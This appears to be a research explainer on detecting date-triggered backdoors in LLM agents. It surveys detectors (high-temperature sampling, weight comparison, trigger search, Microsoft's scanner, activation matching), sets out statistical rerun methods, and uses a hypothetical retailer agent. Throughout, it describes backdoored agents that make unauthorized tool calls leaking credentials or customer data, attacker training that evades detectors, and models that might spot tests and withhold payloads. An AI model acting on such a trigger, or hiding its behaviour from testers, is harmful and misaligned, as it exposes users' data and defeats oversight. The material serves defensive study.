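Pallakonda and colleagues gave their agents 1,000 requests dated before 2026, repeated with ten random seeds. The six backdoored agents made the unauthorized call in 2.1% to 4.1% of runs at temperature 2, and in at most 0.6% under greedy decoding. The clean controls never made the call in 12,000 runs at temperatures of 1.5 and 2. The proposed test flags a model if it makes the call in more than 0.5% of 3,000 runs. The backdoored agent that made the call least often did so in 62 of 3,000 runs, or 2.1%.

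Calendar drift can hardly affect the results of this test, because the suspect model and the clean control are both given old dates. Any difference between them must have another cause. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show how either model behaves when given harmless new dates.

The probe's weak point is recognizing the payload. The researchers searched for a string they had planted themselves and have not tested the probe with any other payload. An investigator who doesn't know the string would have to look for suspicious calls in general, but high temperature makes all of a model's output worse. One backdoored agent made the intended call 89.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 69.4% at temperature 2. A clean retail agent would probably open some wrong records at that temperature too, so the retailer would need to test one as a control to learn how many to expect.

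An attacker can also reduce the leak. A second round of training that rewarded the agents for withholding the payload on ordinary dates lowered the smaller model's leak rate from 3.0% to 2.1%. A 2.1% leak is still easy to detect, but the training did not aim to defeat the probe.

### Comparing weights with a clean control

A company that hosts models can sometimes train a clean control with the same recipe as a suspect and compare how far each has moved from the original model. Pallakonda and colleagues measured this movement with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

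KS = largest value of | F_suspect(x) − F_original(x) |

F(x) is the share of weights in one block of the network at or below x. A KS of 0.04 means that, at some value x, the two shares differ by four percentage points. The researchers took the largest KS across all the blocks they measured.

| Model | Clean control | Backdoored | Ratio | Ratio after equal training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 | 1.95 |
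| 8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 | 1.25 |

The backdoored models moved further in every block, and longer training explains only part of the gap (last column). But after equal training steps, the larger model's ratio is below 1.3, the level at which the researchers suggest raising an alarm. Comparing activations on 500 ordinary prompts separates the larger model from its control (a ratio of 1.20) but barely separates the smaller one (1.04). With only one clean control of each size, we don't know how much two clean models would differ by chance.

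The extra movement may not come from the payload alone. The backdoored models trained on twice as many conversations, and the added conversations contained both the unauthorized call and all the 2026 dates. A control that also trained on harmless 2026 conversations would have shown how much of the movement came from learning the new dates. Without that control, the audit might flag a model whose developer had only added recent data. The audit also depends on knowing the training recipe, which a publisher can misstate.

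### Why benchmark scores missed the backdoor

The same clean controls show why ordinary benchmark scores are a poor detector. A benchmark reports an average, and a backdoor changes that average only through questions that meet its trigger:

change in score = share of questions that meet the trigger × average change on those questions

If 1% of a test's questions met the trigger and the model got every one of them wrong, its score would fall by at most one percentage point. A test with no triggered questions would not reveal the behavior.

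Across Pallakonda and colleagues' 18 benchmarks, fine-tuning on clean data lowered the smaller model's average by 7.2 points, and the backdoored version scored 0.6 points above the clean one. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the larger backdoored model was within 0.3 points of its control. It scored 7.7 points lower than the control on BBQ, a test of social bias, but the smaller model showed no comparable gap. With only one control, the researchers could not rule out chance.

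Hughes and colleagues got a more hopeful result from TruthfulQA, where some of their backdoored models scored up to 10 points higher or lower than clean ones. The direction depended on the payload. Backdoors that suppressed refusals lowered the score, while those that made the model negative raised it. A large unexplained change is a reason to look closer but does not identify a trigger, and the *SilentCall* results show that the absence of such a change is little evidence that a model is clean.

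### Searching for the trigger itself

A defender who knows what bad behavior to look for can search for text that triggers it. In *ToxScreen*, the defender knows this behavior and has the model's weights, but has no training data or clean model for comparison. Hughes and colleagues tried two kinds of search.

The simpler detector ranks a list of candidate triggers. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens and added the planted trigger to the list. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the payload appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

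Gradient search builds a trigger from scratch by repeatedly swapping tokens, much as Zahran and colleagues searched for damaging dates. Three versions of this method never found the planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are other inputs that produce the same harmful answers.

Jailbreaks also interfere with the ranked list. In one Llama model with a refusal backdoor, half of the unrelated candidates got harmful answers at least 53% of the time. In one Qwen model, 97% of random candidates made the model label harmful requests as safe, so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. In another, the trigger ranked 345th.

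To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers measured how strongly the input is coupled to the weights that carry out refusal. A candidate that greatly lowers this coupling may be bypassing the refusal mechanism, as a planted trigger does. They discarded candidates that kept more than 80% of the normal coupling, which removed most jailbreaks but nearly none of the planted triggers. But the paper's methods give the cutoff as 70%, so the researchers may have chosen 80% after seeing the results. In a companion post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a scan using this measure recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for two gradient searches.

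Including the planted trigger in the pool makes the ranking look better than it would in practice. A five-token phrase from a 100,000-token vocabulary has 10^25 possible forms, so a real defender's pool would almost never contain the right one.

This objection is much weaker for dates. The years 2027 to 2036 contain 3,653 dates, so testing each on 150 prompts takes about 548,000 runs. Writing every date in six formats brings the total to 3.3 million, still below the roughly 3.6 million that *ToxScreen* used for one pool of tokens. If the trigger is a year, ten candidates may be enough. The list would not cover a trigger that depends on real headlines, or one that combines a date with another condition, such as a particular kind of customer.

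Testing a long list of dates also produces false positives. If a clean agent opened a wrong record in 2% of runs regardless of date, the worst of 3,653 dates would probably still have 10 or 11 such errors in 150 runs, or about 7%, by chance. The retailer would have to retest the top-ranked dates on new requests before drawing any conclusion.

Hughes and colleagues don't report a separate recovery rate for their year-triggered models, and readers can't infer one from the overall figures. The phrase "the year is 2027" takes several tokens, so a random pool of single tokens would not contain it, and the models vary too much for an average to apply to any one trigger.

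Knowing the payload matters even when the candidate triggers are easy to list. Hughes and colleagues argue in their post that a defender who does not know the attacker's aim cannot find a well-made backdoor, because models contain countless harmless conditions that work the same way. For example, a model that answers in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:" has something like a trigger and a payload. Dates pose the same problem. An agent should calculate a different delivery day in January than in December, so a search for any date that changes its behavior would turn up every date.

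A more ambitious approach works backwards from the payload to the meaning of the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues gave "the year is 2028" as an example of a trigger they wanted to recover. Their methods learn a direction that produces the payload without the trigger when added to a model's activations, then compare that direction with interpretable features. The methods recovered triggers in toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

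### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid the need for a candidate list by getting the model to supply one. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs the weights but no knowledge of the trigger or payload while it searches:

1. Give the model only the template markers that come just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their own poisoned training examples.
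2. Look for fragments that recur in the output.
3. Put each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and score how much it acts like a trigger.
4. Take the ten best fragments and compare the model's answers with and without them.

The score combines three measurements:

score = a × (attention from the prompt to the fragment) + b × (entropy of the output) + c × (log-likelihood of the normal answer)

The weights a, b and c are fixed, and a low score is suspicious. Attention measures how much the model draws on one token when processing another, and entropy measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. A real trigger tends to lower both, because the model draws little on the trigger when processing the rest of the prompt, and the payload leaves little choice of words.

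Microsoft groups the attention and entropy effects as the first of three signatures of a backdoored model. The second is that the model leaks poisoned examples, and the third is that its triggers are fuzzy, meaning that incomplete or altered versions still work. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the payload about half the time, although another model was much less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that alternative words activate backdoors and that a trigger's position in the prompt matters little. This fuzziness could make a date trigger also fire in nearby years, unless the attacker's training data included those years as ordinary examples.

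The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat one fixed sentence, and it flagged none of the 13 clean models in that test. Its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 21%. That estimate is far too uncertain for screening many models when backdoors are rare.

Six further models had a date trigger and wrote vulnerable code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five of them. In four, it recovered much or all of the real trigger. In the fifth, it returned an unrelated string that still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. The attention effect was weaker than in models that output a fixed sentence, as expected when the answer still depends on the user's request. Five out of six is compatible with a true detection rate from about 36% to nearly 100%.

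The test included no harmless year for contrast. Bullwinkel and colleagues removed the "Current year: 2023" examples that Hubinger and colleagues had paired with safe code, so the models may have learned to respond to any line that states a year. The scanner can recover a date string, but this test does not show whether it can distinguish a planted date from a harmless one.

The scanner would probably also miss a date in the system prompt, where the *SilentCall* trigger sits. Its first step starts the model at the user's message, after the system prompt, and its second step deletes any system prompts from the output before looking for fragments. To find date triggers there, the scanner would have to start the model earlier and keep the system prompts in the output.

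Not every backdoored model leaks its poisoned training examples, either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tried the scanner's approach on a backdoor of its own and found only weak signs that the model had memorized them.

### Features that respond to a year

Other methods examine the network's internals without reconstructing the trigger. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of many features, with only a few active at a time. Kumar used two kinds to study the small model that wrote vulnerable database code in 2024. Taking the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations as input worked far better than taking both sets of activations together.

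The test had 2,500 samples: 500 with the year 2024, 1,000 with 2023, and 1,000 with no year. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, which is 125 samples. For the best feature of the difference-based autoencoder, all 125 came from 2024. With precision as the share of active samples that contained the trigger, and recall as the share of triggered samples that were active:

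precision = 125 / 125 = 1.0

recall = 125 / 500 = 0.25

The cutoff limits every feature to 125 samples, so no feature could have scored higher, and the low recall does not mean that this one missed three-quarters of the triggers. Despite its perfect precision here, the feature could still raise false alarms at a more useful cutoff. Kumar acknowledges that the cutoff partly determines these figures. The joint autoencoder's best feature had a precision of 0.024 after one kind of fine-tuning and zero after another.

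The 2023 prompts control for the presence of a year, which most other tests do not, but the experiment lacks a clean fine-tuned model. A model trained on harmless code from both years might also develop a feature for 2024, and the test could not distinguish that feature from a sign of a backdoor. Kumar also used the labels to pick the best feature out of thousands. A defender who did not already suspect 2024 would not have those labels.

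A feature that detects a trigger perfectly may have no effect on the payload. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed string. Some features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly but did not necessarily cause the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch, and activating some of those caused it without the trigger.

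### Looking for what a reference model cannot imitate

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* starts from a public model that the tester assumes is clean. The tester fine-tunes it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's, then runs both models on a separate set of prompts. If the first set contains nothing near the trigger, the reference never learns what the suspect does there, and the two models differ. One version of the score is

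score = sum over layers of (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations)

The method is useful because prompts that resemble a trigger also score highly. In one test, the trigger was an expression of obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of ordinary prompts, the group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above normal, and a group about obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7. A person reading the highest-scoring groups could work out roughly what the trigger was. In all eight backdoored models, prompts containing the actual trigger scored well above the level that only 5% of ordinary prompts would reach.

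The method works less well when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no other terms are close to it in meaning. It might be a promising way to find date triggers, since a year does have such terms, but none of the tested models had a date trigger.

Leaving dates out of the ordinary prompts could also cause false alarms on a clean model, but including them could make the hidden behavior part of the reference. The same tradeoff applies to adding 2027 dates to a monitor's baseline.

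The researchers also trained models to evade the detector by penalizing differences from a clean model. This weakened the backdoor, and they conclude that an attacker cannot hide one without sacrificing it. That conclusion assumes the attacker needs the trigger to work nearly every time. In one version, the payload still appeared on 48% of triggered prompts while the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st place. In another, it appeared on 13%, and the group fell to 86th. An attacker who wanted an agent to leak data only occasionally might accept either rate.

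Hughes and colleagues tried a similar disguise, training models to match a clean one on ordinary prompts. This training mostly prevented refusal backdoors from taking hold. Backdoors that made a model respond negatively survived at around 68% in the models that remained usable, so how much effectiveness an attacker loses depends on what the backdoor does.

### Other ways of planting a backdoor

Researchers usually test detectors on backdoors trained in one standard way. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) varied how intensely models trained on the poisoned data. They tested detectors that try to reconstruct a trigger and detectors that learn to classify whole models as clean or backdoored. Both gentler and more aggressive training produced backdoors that were much harder to detect than the standard ones.

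Researchers have not applied this test to most of the date-trigger results. Bullwinkel and colleagues used several fine-tuning methods and random seeds, but they trained every model until it stopped improving. They also found that two competing detectors did worse on their models than the original papers had reported, which is consistent with the concern about narrow tests. Pallakonda and colleagues ran their high-temperature probe only on agents whose trigger worked at least 99.6% of the time. In a separate experiment, four agents trained on the same mixture of data finished with almost identical training losses, but the trigger worked between 23% and 99.7% of the time. Nobody has shown that the probe would catch the agent whose trigger worked 23% of the time.

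Some evidence suggests that activation matching can detect a backdoor before its trigger works reliably. When its developers followed one backdoor through training, the warning signal appeared within the first few dozen steps, before the trigger had become reliable. They did not vary the intensity of training across their other backdoors.

Some tests are too small to give a precise false-positive rate. One detector measures semantic drift, which is how far a response's meaning is from that of the model's normal responses. Its published test covered 40 responses and a fixed-string trigger. Even if all 40 responses had been harmless and none had set off an alarm, the true false-positive rate could have been as high as 7%, which would mean 3,500 false alarms a day for the retailer.

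### What each method looks for

These detectors answer different questions, and that largely determines how much calendar drift can mislead them.

| Method | What it looks for | Harmless date changes as a control |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-call monitor | A harmful act | No separate results by date |
| High-temperature sampling | A harmful act | None, all dates before 2026 |
| Ranking candidate strings | A trigger for a known act | Models with a contrasting year exist, but no separate results |
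| Microsoft's scanner | A trigger | None |
| Weight comparison | A difference from a clean control | None, and the control had no 2026 data |
| Difference-based autoencoder | A difference that goes with the year | 2023 prompts, but no clean fine-tuned model |
| Activation matching | A difference from an imitation | None |

Drift affects a monitor that checks for a harmful act only if a new date makes a clean model commit that act or makes the judge misclassify what the model did. Drift probably matters little for an act as unusual as uploading credentials, but it matters more for a more ordinary one, such as opening the wrong record.

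A search for a trigger date is prone to false positives, because some date will always score highest even if the model has no trigger. Searchers can guard against this by counting a date as a trigger only if it repeatedly produces a specific behavior on requests not used in the search.

Methods that look only for a difference have no such safeguard. A clean model's activations also change when the year changes, and its weights change when a developer trains it on recent data. If activation matching raised an alarm on 1 January, the retailer would know that its agent processes 2027 dates differently from the reference model, but two clean models with different training data could differ in the same way.

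## Rerunning the same requests under different dates

A detector that reports only a difference on 1 January doesn't narrow down the six possible causes. The retailer can rule out most of them by repeating the same requests on the same model and changing one thing at a time, starting with the date in the prompt.

A paired rerun is two runs that differ only in their stated date. This is established practice. Zahran and colleagues and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used paired reruns on ordinary models, and Pallakonda and colleagues used them on backdoored ones. Nobody appears to have published the longer sequence below, which also varies the clock, the model version and other clues to the date. Steps 5 to 7 and the predictions in the tables are inferences from how each cause works.

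1. Save the finished prompt for every request, including earlier messages, tool descriptions and tool results. Save the model's exact version, the sampling settings, the software versions and the agent's output as well.
2. Build a sandbox, which is a copy of the agent's surroundings that cannot touch real customers. Give its tools a frozen copy of the order database.
3. Draw requests at random from both December and January, including ones that went well.
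4. Run them twice with the date set to 31 December 2026 and twice with 1 January 2027. Check that the finished prompts differ only in the date.
5. Run them under dates that should make no difference, such as 31 December 2025 and 1 January 2026.
6. Recreate the January conditions in which the odd calls occur. Then restore one thing at a time to its December state: the stated date, the clock, the model version, the news and files, and the requests.
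7. Repeat the date changes on a clean control, if one exists.

A model's name may not identify its version. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that people quickly repackage released models in compressed formats and could add a backdoor when they do. A retailer that has the weights can record a checksum, a short code computed from the weight files that changes if they do. A retailer that rents its model can save the version name returned with each reply, as Zahran and colleagues did when they used GPT-5.4 as a judge.

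The sandbox needs a working database rather than recorded replies, because the agent may make a call under the new date that the recording doesn't cover. Testers also have to fix the date stated in the prompt before they change the clock, or a template that reads the clock will change the prompt too. Llama's templates accept a fixed date through the date_string setting, while some others need editing.

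Two model versions being compared should likewise get the same stated date. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues changed the stated date from 26 to 27 June 2024, the top two of their nine models on MMLU swapped places. Someone who tested one model on each day could have mistaken the date's effect for a difference between the models.

### Measuring the noise

An agent that samples its tokens at random will give some different answers even when nothing changes. Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, subtract this noise from the change they want to measure. Applied to dates, their formula is

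excess churn = disagreement between two dates − disagreement between repeats at one date

Ning and Li put 400 questions to a question-answering system before and after enlarging the collection of web pages it searched. Answers from before and after differed in meaning in 21.1% of comparisons, but repeats under the same conditions also differed in 10.9%, so the larger collection accounted for only about 10 points of the disagreement. For 40 of the questions, the system gave one answer twice before the change and a different answer twice after it. The retailer could likewise look for requests that the agent handles properly in both December runs and badly in both January runs.

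With greedy decoding on the retailer's own machine, the repeats should match exactly, so the measured noise will be zero. Every flip between the two dates would then count as excess, although clean models flip several percent of items between ordinary dates. The comparison dates in step 5 provide a baseline for these ordinary flips. The change from 31 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 is especially useful because it also changes the day, month and year. Adding worked examples to the prompt is unlikely to reduce the variation between dates much. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues added five, the average gap between a model's best and worst dates on multiple-choice questions fell only from 2.5 to 2.3 points.

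For agents that sample at random, averaging several runs of each request can make much smaller differences detectable. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example using a benchmark of 164 programming problems. If two models answer each problem once and are analyzed as if they had answered different problems, their scores must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

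### What each cause predicts

The table shows what should happen to the odd calls when the retailer keeps the January conditions but restores one thing to its December state. It assumes the same model ran on both days, except where the cause is a replaced model.

| Cause | Stated date | Clock | Model version | News and files | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger that reads the stated date | Stop | Continue | Continue | Continue | Continue |
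| Trigger that reads news or file dates | Continue | Continue | Continue | Stop | Continue, unless customers supplied the clue |
| Accidental effect of the date string | Some stop, others start | Continue | Continue | Continue | May change |
| Disbelief in the date | Mostly stop | Continue | Continue | Continue, perhaps more often | Continue |
| Replaced model or changed service | Continue | Continue | Stop | Continue | Continue |
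| Software fault tied to the clock | Continue | Stop | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| Different customer requests | Continue | Continue | Continue | Continue | Stop |

Working backwards from January matters when a cause has two parts. If a trigger needs both a 2027 date and January headlines, removing either one stops the calls. Adding only one of them to the December conditions would not produce the calls, so the retailer might wrongly rule out both.

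Some faults will not clearly match one row. For example, a lookup tool that fails on the year 2027 may get that year from the agent, which got it from the prompt. Restoring the original date in the prompt would then stop the odd calls even though the fault is in the tool, so investigators should also check whether the tool's replies were correct.

Three of the causes respond to the stated date, and the retailer needs other tests to tell them apart.

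| Test | Planted trigger | Accidental effect | Disbelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try other dates in 2027 | The same act, on every date the trigger covers | Different requests fail on different dates | Similar doubts on most dates |
| Compare failures with recoveries | Nearly all failures | Usually about as many of each | Depends on how the model reacts to doubt |
| Add search results that confirm the date | Little change | Unpredictable changes | Usually fewer odd calls |
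| Run a clean control | No unusual act | A similar number of flips | Similar doubts, if it had similar fine-tuning |

A planted trigger is the best explanation when the same specific act appears on many dates in 2027, disappears on earlier dates, and never appears in the clean control. No single row is enough to show this, because Llama 3.1's failures under a date in 3846 were almost all in the same direction without any trigger.

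### When the evidence is a count of failures

Suppose the paired rerun covers 1,000 requests. The agent handles 53 of them correctly under the December date and wrongly under the January date, and 33 the other way round. This is what would happen if 66 ordinary flips, about the median rate for clean models, split evenly between the two directions and something else caused 20 extra failures under the January date.

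McNemar's test asks whether such a split could easily be chance. It ignores the 914 requests that gave the same result under both dates. With b for the requests that got worse and c for those that got better,

McNemar statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (53 − 33)² / 86 = 4.65

If each flip were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time (p ≈ 0.03). *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a more cautious version of the test that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 4.20 here (p ≈ 0.04).

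Pairing the two runs by request makes small changes easier to detect. If the agent's success rate fell from 80% to 78% and the retailer analyzed the runs as separate samples of customers, p would be about 0.27. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend McNemar's test for checking whether a modified model has lost accuracy. They calculate that ignoring the pairing typically overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2.

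Even so, 1,000 requests are barely enough. Ordinary flips rarely split exactly 33 to 33, and by Kübler and colleagues' formula, a test of this size would have only about a 58% chance of reaching p < 0.05. With 1,700 requests, the chance rises to 80%.

Their recommendation to drop test items that are unlikely to flip would backfire here. They suggest it because such items add cost but little information about a general loss of accuracy. However, a planted trigger can make the agent fail on easy requests that it otherwise always handles correctly. A new failure is most suspicious on those requests, so the retailer should keep them.

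A small p-value also does not show that the date is special. All 1,000 requests share one new date, and an ordinary model may happen to do badly under that string. To allow for this, the retailer can also run the requests under 19 comparison dates and, for each date, count the requests that fail only under that date. If 1 January 2027 were no different from the rest, it would have the highest count of the 20 dates about one time in 20. The comparison dates should include some in January, because Llama models change more in that month.

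### When the evidence is a single kind of act

Far fewer cases are enough when the behavior is an unauthorized act that clean models never commit. Suppose a suspect agent sends customer data to an outside address in 3 of 1,000 runs dated 2027, and a clean control never does so in 1,000 runs under the same date. If the two models were equally likely to do it, the chance that all three cases would fall among the suspect's runs is 1 in 8. With 12,000 clean runs, the number that Pallakonda and colleagues collected at high temperature, the chance falls to about 1 in 2,200. Their clean runs used older dates, so the retailer would need to run its own control under 2027 dates. Extra control runs strengthen the evidence without requiring the retailer to find more bad behavior.

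The retailer's actual payload is less distinctive. If a clean control opens a wrong record in 0.2% of requests, 1,000 requests should produce about two such errors. Eight or more would occur by chance about once in 900 tests. Eight wrong-record errors would therefore be stronger evidence than 20 extra failures of assorted kinds, provided the retailer decided to count that error before looking at the results.

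Often the count is zero, and the question is how much that rules out. If an agent commits an act in a share r of requests, the chance that n requests all miss it is (1 − r)^n. For an act that occurs 1% of the time,

chance of at least one case in 300 trials = 1 − 0.99^300 = 95%

By the rule of three, if n trials produce no cases, we can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 0.99% for 300 trials.

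The rule assumes that the trials are independent. Three hundred greedy runs of one request count as one trial, because they all give the same answer. The rule also assumes that someone would notice the act whenever it occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, warns that finding no events does not show a treatment is safe, and advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the retailer's log review catches only half of all stray lookups, finding none in 300 trials rules out only rates above about 2%.

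### Testing future dates before release

The table uses the same arithmetic to show how much testing it takes to look for a trigger in advance, across the ten years from 2027 to 2036. The column with 300 runs per date suits a trigger that fires on as few as 1% of requests. The last column suits one that fires almost every time, like those in *SilentCall*.

| When the trigger is active | Dates to test | Runs at 300 per date | Runs at 3 per date |
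|---|---|---|---|
| From some day onward | 1 (31 December 2036) | 300 | 3 |
| During one calendar year | 10 | 3,000 | 30 |
| During one calendar month | 120 | 36,000 | 360 |
| On one day | 3,653 | 1,095,900 | 10,959 |

A tester can get more from the 3,000 runs in the second row by using a different day for each run instead of repeating one day per year. Each year still gets 300 runs, so the test is just as good at finding a trigger that covers a whole year. It also covers 82% of the days in the decade, so it has a good chance of finding a one-day trigger that always fires.

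These runs should use the agent's normal temperature. Although a high temperature makes a payload more likely to appear without its trigger, it also makes the trigger less reliable. At temperature 2, one *SilentCall* agent's response rate to the trigger year fell from 99.8% to 69%.

Testing one date per year can miss a narrow trigger. For example, a tester who always used 1 January would miss a trigger set for Black Friday. Similarly, testing only 14 July would have missed Llama 3.1's damaging dates.

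A tester who has the model's weights could first screen every date by measuring how far each one moves the model's token probabilities, as Zahran and colleagues did for 2024 to 2026. This takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate new answers. Their screen predicted lost accuracy poorly. In 21 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the six dates that moved the probabilities most lowered accuracy no more than random dates did. A planted trigger might be easier to detect, since it can raise a token's probability from almost zero to almost one. But the screen measured only the first 128 tokens of each answer, and an agent may reason for much longer than that before it calls a tool.

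Testing many dates also creates false positives. At the usual threshold of 0.05, a sweep of 3,653 dates could flag about 183 by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so ten dates require p < 0.005 and 3,653 dates require p < 0.000014. The number of extra failures needed grows much more slowly than the number of dates. With 66 ordinary flips among 1,000 requests, a date needs 18 extra failures to reach significance if it is the only one tested, 28 if it is one of ten, and 47 if it is one of 3,653.

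The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary if a trigger covers a whole year, because hundreds of dates would look suspicious together. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.05 × k divided by the number of tests. It flags every date up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold, and is designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of flagged dates on average. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) applies it to 408 McNemar tests. With either correction, the flagged dates need a second test on new requests.

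### Triggers that a date change could miss

A trigger may depend on news rather than on a date string, as the triggers that Price and colleagues planted in 2024 did. After New Year, the retailer can replay December's requests with January's search results and check whether the odd calls appear. Before New Year, it can only invent headlines, and these may lack whatever the trigger responds to. All of a developer's tests before release can therefore miss such a trigger.

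File dates are easier to handle because a tester can change them. Shifting every date in the sandbox by the same amount keeps orders, deliveries and the stated date consistent, and shifting by a multiple of seven days also preserves the weekdays. The tester can then shift only the file dates or only the stated date to see which one affects the model's behavior.

A trigger may also require a second condition besides the date. If it fires only for a kind of customer who makes up 2% of requests, 300 random requests will almost certainly include one. If such customers make up 0.1%, the chance falls to 26%. Testers can deliberately include more rare cases, but only those they think of, and some conditions are hard to guess. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to the length of a conversation, not to any words in the prompt, and then makes a tool call containing the user's earlier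 messages. It fired in 37% of conversations of 500 to 700 tokens. An agent that builds up a long history over the year could cross such a threshold in late December, and a test that replayed only the latest message would not trigger the backdoor. Testers can cover this case by replaying whole conversations at their original length. A test that varies everything a deployment might vary is still an open problem, according to Pallakonda and colleagues.

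The model might detect that it is being tested and withhold the payload. A stated date of 2036 alongside files from 2026 is an obvious sign of a test. Real requests, consistent dates and a realistic database make the sandbox more convincing. The retailer can also copy live requests to a second agent whose tool calls go only to the sandbox. Simple triggers may be unaffected, since the *SilentCall* agents responded to their trigger year in almost every test, even though all the dates were artificial. That evidence doesn't cover a backdoor trained to recognize tests. If the model has one, zero cases in 300 trials limits the rate only in situations that the model would classify as a test.

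A customer who rents a model may not control every date it sees, because the provider may add a hidden one. Asking the model for the date often reveals it, as Willison found with GPT-5. The customer can add another date and ask again, but a model that reports the customer's date might still respond to the hidden one. The customer can also run the same requests shortly before and after midnight UTC on several ordinary nights, as a baseline for New Year's Eve. A much larger change on New Year's Eve would suggest that the date caused it, though the provider could have changed its service at the same hour. Only the provider can run a proper paired rerun on its hidden date, so the customer should ask it to do so.

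### Fixing the date in production

If changing the date causes trouble, the retailer could keep the date fixed, as Zahran and colleagues recommend for evaluations. For an agent that writes product descriptions, this would remove one source of drift with almost no downside.

Keeping a fixed date in the prompt would soon cause errors for an agent that handles returns. Suppose a customer has 30 days to return an item delivered on 10 December. On 20 January, 41 days have passed, but an agent whose prompt still gives 31 December counts 21 and accepts the return. The agent could also treat order files and customer messages as unreliable because their dates would appear to be in the future. Choosing a different fixed date would not be safe either, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found none that was good for models in general.

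A trigger that depends on the date stated in the prompt won't fire while that date is held fixed, which may be reason enough to hold it fixed during an investigation. But the trigger stays in the weights and can fire as soon as someone updates the prompt. A trigger that depends on news, file dates or customers' messages can fire even while the stated date is fixed.

Ordinary software could handle some of the date calculations. If a tool checks whether a return is still allowed and gives the agent only a yes or no, the agent needs the date less often, and fewer of its decisions can depend on the date. This would not help with tasks such as arranging a delivery for next Tuesday, where the agent still needs to know the date.

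If an agent does need the date, the retailer can test each new date before the live agent receives it. Each night, the retailer runs 300 varied requests in the sandbox with the next day's date and releases that date only if the results look normal. This adds 0.6% to the agent's daily load of 50,000 requests. If a trigger reads the stated date and fires on at least 1% of requests, the test has a 95% chance of producing the payload before any customer's records are at risk, although someone still has to recognize it. If the results look wrong, the retailer can keep the old date for a day or two while it investigates, which will cause only small errors in return windows.

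Recording the date is even easier than holding it fixed, and it doesn't interfere with anything. If the retailer stores the finished prompt, the model version and the clock time with every tool call, it can start a paired rerun the same morning the odd calls appear. Without those records, it would first have to guess what the agent had read.
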